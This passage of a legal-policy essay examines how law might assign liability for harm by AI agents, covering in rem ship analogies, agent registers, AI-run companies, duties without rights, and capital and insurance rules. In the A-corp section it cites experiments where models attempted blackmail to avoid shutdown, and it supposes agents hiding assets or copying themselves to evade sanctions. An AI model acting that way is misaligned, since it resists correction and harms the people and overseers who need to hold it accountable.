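They compare this agent to a ship. Under maritime law, a court can arrest a ship in port and hear a claim against the ship itself, called an action *in rem* ("against a thing"). If the owners do not defend it, the court can sell the ship and pay the claimant from the proceeds. The rule exists because the owners may live abroad or hide behind a chain of shell companies, while the ship is within the court's reach in the harbour.

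Leibo and colleagues regard personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can separate, and they do not ask whether an AI system really is a person. On their view, a society could subject an AI agent to sanctions without giving it a vote. A court might then seize the agent's operating funds or "arrest" its software.

American judges have sometimes written about ships this way. In 1840 the captain of the brig *Malek Adhel* attacked several vessels without the knowledge of its owners in New York. In 1844 the US Supreme Court treated the brig as the offender and upheld its confiscation, although the owners were innocent. English judges now describe actions against ships differently. In *The Indian Grace (No 2)* (1997), the Indian government had won a small judgment in India against a shipowner over a damaged cargo, and then brought a larger claim in England against a ship.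 The House of Lords stopped the second claim, holding that an action against a ship is in reality an action against its owner.

*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* supports the English view and applies similar reasoning to New Zealand's Whanganui River, another of Leibo and colleagues' examples. Strictly speaking, the legal person there is an organisation of human beings with rights and duties concerning the river. It is distinct from the river itself, since a parliament can create or abolish a legal person but not a river.

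This disagreement matters less to the victim than a difference between ships and software. A ship is valuable and nobody can copy it, but a court that seized the agent's software would give the patient a file that the developer can reproduce for nothing. Leibo and colleagues recognize that a sanctioned agent might copy itself and get fresh credentials, much as a failed business reopens under another name, whereas a human being cannot easily acquire a new body and new acquaintances to escape a penalty. They therefore propose a register. An agent would need a certificate to do business, the companies that run the large models would refuse to serve an agent without one, and a court could seize the certificate. Registration might also require capital or insurance, a modern version of the Roman slave's peculium.

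Such a register might work well, but it weakens the case for personhood, because whoever applies for the certificate and puts up the money could be the defendant. Leibo and colleagues reply that the owner may later die or disappear. But the deposit or the insurance policy would remain, and the law could let a victim claim on either without calling the agent a person. An owner who hides on purpose is unlikely to register the agent at all.

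Shruti Rajagopalan reaches a similar conclusion in the paper excerpted by Marginal Revolution. She distinguishes agents that one firm both builds and deploys, agents whose developer and deployer are separate but known, and agents with no identifiable developer or deployer. Existing liability rules fail for the last group because there is nobody to hold responsible. Personhood would give the plaintiff a defendant to name, but that defendant would have no representative or assets, and there would be no way to stop it. She would instead borrow from the rules for aircraft, ships, drones and lorries, which require registration and proof of financial responsibility and allow the activity to be suspended. The clinic's agent belongs in her second group, so the patient has two known companies to sue.

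### Companies run by AI

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib agree that human beings should often answer for their agents, but do not think this will be enough. Suppose a Walmart employee goes on a killing spree. It would be perverse if the law could hold only Walmart liable, since the employee knows his own plans and can choose not to carry them out. Similarly, an AI agent makes many decisions its owner never sees, and an owner who checked them all would lose the benefit of having an agent.

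One proposed solution is the "A-corp", short for algorithmic corporation, a company that human beings own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. The government would issue it a digital key, and anything an agent did without the key would not count as the company's act. Accursius had a similar rule for towns, under which the townsmen's acts counted as the town's only if a bell had been rung. The AI manager holding the key could lend limited powers to other agents, and a register would name the human owners so that a victim could find them.

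The key gives the victim thin identity. The argument for thick identity is more ambitious, and runs as follows:

1. AI agents need resources, above all computing power, to achieve any goal.
2. They would hold those resources through the A-corp.
3. A court that awards damages takes some of the resources away, and so makes the goal harder to reach.
4. The AI manager therefore has a reason to avoid causing harm, and to share control only with agents that have the same goals.

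CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026), a shorter account by the same three writers, adds that an A-corp whose agents work against one another will waste its resources and dissolve, so coherent A-corps will survive. None of this requires an AI system to be conscious. The argument also reverses an older one by the law professor Lynn LoPucki, who wanted to ban businesses run by algorithms because he expected them to be useful mainly for crime.

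The steps are plausible for an agent that plans ahead and controls a budget. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments in which models attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down. A system that will do that may well respond to the threat of losing its computing power, but it may also respond by hiding its assets. The argument from survival is less reassuring, because a failing A-corp may injure people before it runs out of money.

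Liability also cannot deter mistakes like the one the clinic's agent made, because the agent did not choose to misread the message. Liability could help only if an AI manager decided to spend money on a precaution, such as a nurse to check doubtful messages. That manager would make the same calculation as a human one, and would spend no more on the nurse than it expected to lose without her.

### Duties without rights

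*Law-Following AI*, by O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that the law treat an AI agent as a "legal actor", which has legal duties but need not have any rights. Developers would train agents to refuse illegal instructions, as a conscientious employee would. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about "AI henchmen", agents so loyal that they will break any law their users want broken.

This proposal avoids several of the difficulties above. The agent needs no bank account or lawyer, because the duty works through its training. The duty might also close the gap in vicarious liability. If the agent had a legal duty to read messages as carefully as a nurse must, misreading one would be a breach, and a legislature could make the clinic liable for that breach as the clinic is for a nurse's.

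But obeying the law will not prevent honest mistakes. An agent can refuse to forge a prescription because it recognises forgery as illegal, but it can't avoid misreading a message simply by deciding to. The proposal is therefore strongest against deliberate wrongs, such as the fraud by a business agent in Ramakrishnan's argument about intention. Imposing duties without rights also has an ugly history in the American law of slavery, which punished people it refused to recognise as persons. That history is a reason to keep the question of rights open in case AI systems turn out to have interests of their own, and O'Keefe and colleagues do not rule rights out.

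### Personhood as a liability shield

In 2017 Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant published what is still the main argument against electronic persons. They accepted that the law could create such persons, but objected that people would use them to avoid liability. Their precedent was the International Tin Council, a legal person that a group of states had set up to steady the price of tin. In 1985 it ran out of money, owing hundreds of millions of pounds. Its creditors sued the member states, and the House of Lords held that the states were not liable for the council's debts. Although no English court could make them pay, the states later paid part of the money in a settlement.

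Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar in Singapore, adds that the gaps in existing law are often overstated, and that personhood would move responsibility away from people who already have it. A company that could shift a risk to an electronic person would have a reason to do so. He grants that ordinary companies also shift risk, since their shareholders can lose only what they invested. Legislatures tolerate this limit because it encourages people to start businesses, so a defender of AI persons needs to identify a comparable benefit.

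The clinic's figures show how strong the shield could be. Suppose a statute makes the agent a person, gives it $50,000 of the clinic's money, and lets patients sue only the agent. After each claim, the clinic replaces the agent and gives the new one another $50,000. One misreading in four still causes a loss of $400,000, but the agent can pay only $50,000 of it. The expected payout is 1/4 × $50,000 = $12,500 a year.

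A clinic liable for the full expected loss of $100,000 would buy the $60,000 review, but the owner of the $50,000 agent would not, because review would save it only $12,500. The owner would not even pay a nurse $12,000 to check the doubtful messages, since catching 70 per cent of the misreadings would save it $8,750. The agent is judgment-proof for most of the loss, so a patient with heart damage recovers an eighth of what she is owed.

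All this depends on the words "only the agent". If the clinic stayed liable for its own negligence, it would still have to buy the review, and the agent's $50,000 would be extra money for patients hurt despite reasonable care. Arbel and colleagues take this position, since the owners of an A-corp could still be responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. Bryson and her co-authors' objection is therefore much stronger against a statute that substitutes the agent for its owner than against one that adds the agent as another defendant. But business groups would probably press for substitution, because adding a defendant wouldn't benefit them.

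### Many small entities and one shared defect

Requiring more capital is the obvious reply, but it may fail for reasons Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank has modelled. In a paper posted in November, he treats AI personhood as a grant of limited liability and asks when the owners would still take enough care (abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026).

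His first finding concerns the cost of creating an AI entity, which is almost nothing. An owner can therefore divide its activity among many entities, each with little money. Suppose the law requires $200 of capital for each urgent message an entity handles in a year. With one entity for its 2,000 messages, the clinic has to put up $400,000, enough to compensate a patient in full. It can divide the same messages and the same money among several entities:

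| Entities | Capital of each | Expected payout a year | Shortfall for an injured patient | Does the clinic buy the $60,000 review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $400,000 | $100,000 | None | Yes |
| 2 | $200,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 | No |
| 10 | $40,000 | $10,000 | $360,000 | No |

In every row, the clinic has set aside $400,000 and broken no rule. It stops paying for the review once it has two entities, because each patient can recover money from only one of them.

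Zucca also worries that many entities run on the same model, so one defect can affect all of them at once. Suppose each of the developer's 100 clinics has a single entity with $400,000, which is more than enough in an ordinary year. One night a faulty update leads to five serious injuries at every clinic. The patients lose $200 million, but the entities hold only $40 million in total, so the patients bear the remaining $160 million.

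The developer is the one company that could have prevented this, but Zucca calculates that under current liability rules a developer bears only a small fraction of the harm its defects cause. He compares the arrangement to a securitisation, in which a bank bundles its loans and sells them to investors. Regulators require the bank to keep at least 5 per cent of the risk, so that it has some reason to lend carefully. If the developer kept 5 per cent of the patients' shortfall, it would pay $8 million. Zucca concludes that it should keep nearly all of the loss the clinics' entities cannot pay. If nobody can observe how careful it has been, it should bear the full harm. Investors in a securitisation can also study the loans and decide what to pay for them, but the patients never agreed to take on the risk and cannot price it.

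His argument also undermines a standard method of setting capital. European Union regulators require an insurer to hold enough capital to survive the coming year with a probability of 99.5 per cent. Suppose the faulty update has a 1 in 500 chance of happening each year. The average loss is $400,000 a year, so a precaution that prevents it for $100,000 is well worth buying. But the event is too rare to affect a 99.5 per cent calculation, so the developer would have to hold the same capital with or without the precaution.

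These figures are invented and can be compared only with the abstract's conclusions. A model like this does not show how many owners would split their agents. Some would not bother, and a regulator might notice a clinic with ten identical entities. But the incentive is strong, and splitting software takes far less effort than splitting a fleet of lorries.

### Capital, insurance and recourse to the owner

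The clinic's case suggests how much capital would be enough if nobody could split an entity. The clinic expects to lose a quarter of the agent's capital each year, so it will buy the $60,000 review once the agent holds more than $240,000. A patient injured despite the review could still be up to $160,000 short. At $400,000 the agent can pay in full for one injury, but the clinic has then tied up as much money as it would have owed without the new legal person, and gains only a cap on its losses if things go worse than expected.

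Compulsory insurance ties up less money. If the policy covers the whole loss and not just the agent's $50,000, the insurer will charge at least $100,000 a year without review and much less with it, so the clinic will buy the review. The patient is paid either way, but she could claim on the same policy if the clinic held it. Chesterman makes the same point about a central fund, which would pay victims much as an insurance scheme does and so make the agent's personality "a mere formality". Insurance for AI persons would also be as hard to find as other AI insurance.

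The most direct solution for an agent with too little money to pay is to hold its owner liable for the rest. Courts can already make shareholders pay a company's debts when the shareholders have abused the company form, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. Courts do this rarely, and a clinic that gave its agent the $50,000 required by statute has arguably not abused the form. A statute could go further and make the owner pay every shortfall. That would protect the patient, but the agent would be an extra step between her and the clinic.

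Zucca proposes adding together the liability of all entities under common control, which would restore the $400,000 in every row of the table. He would also make developers liable for defects in their models and require them to hold capital to pay for those defects. He would judge capital rules by the incentives they create as well as by whether the entities stay solvent. With these changes, limited liability for AI entities could be compatible with sensible care, because the owner and the developer would pay more of the loss. A legislature can make them do so without creating an AI person.

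### Personhood bans, the Law Commission and Argentina

The law already treats AI systems as objects, and some American states have explicitly ruled out making them legal persons. Idaho passed a statute in 2022 that denies personhood to artificial intelligence, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". North Dakota excluded AI from its definition of a person in 2023, and in 2024 Utah barred its government bodies, including courts, from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI. The other items on these lists suggest that legislators were at least as worried about personhood for rivers and lakes. An Ohio bill of 2025, which concentrates on AI, would declare AI systems non-sentient, stop them from owning property or serving as company officers, and make their owners or users responsible for harm.

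Statutes like Idaho's block the kind of electronic person the European Parliament imagined, but they do not settle who should pay the patient. They probably would not prevent an A-corp, because the legal person is a company with human owners, although other rules about who may run a company might. They also do not clearly forbid a legislature from giving an AI agent duties without making it a person.

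The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, considered the question in a July 2025 discussion paper but made no recommendation. It was concerned about harm for which no existing person would be liable, and raised legal personality for AI as one possible, perhaps radical, response. It also recognised that developers might use AI legal persons to shield themselves from liability. The Commission thought that current systems might not be advanced enough to justify the change, but that the speed of development made it worth discussing.

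Argentina has come closest to legislating for companies run by AI. On 29 May 2026 its government sent Congress a bill to create "automated companies", which would answer with their own assets for harm their AI agents caused. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib approve of that rule but object that the bill has no registry, digital keys or disclosure of owners, so a victim may be unable to find out which company's agent hurt her. The bill does require the word "Automatizada" in the company's name, but they think this labels the company without controlling it.

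Reports disagree about whether Argentina's original bill on automated companies required a responsible person. *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in July that the bill required a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability. According to iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026), the original text did not require a responsible person, and the government changed course in August after critics asked who would answer if something went wrong. Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing bloc in the Senate, said then that a natural or legal person would have to take responsibility for each automated company. The bill was still a proposal in late September, when iProfesional's *Milei impulsa proyecto para crear empresas sin empleados* (2026) reported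 that experts were alarmed by it.

The final wording matters because Bullrich spoke both of physical people who would be responsible and of a management body that included at least one legal person competent to control automated systems. If another company can fill that role, the owner of an automated company could set up a second one with $50,000, and a victim would have two defendants that cannot pay.
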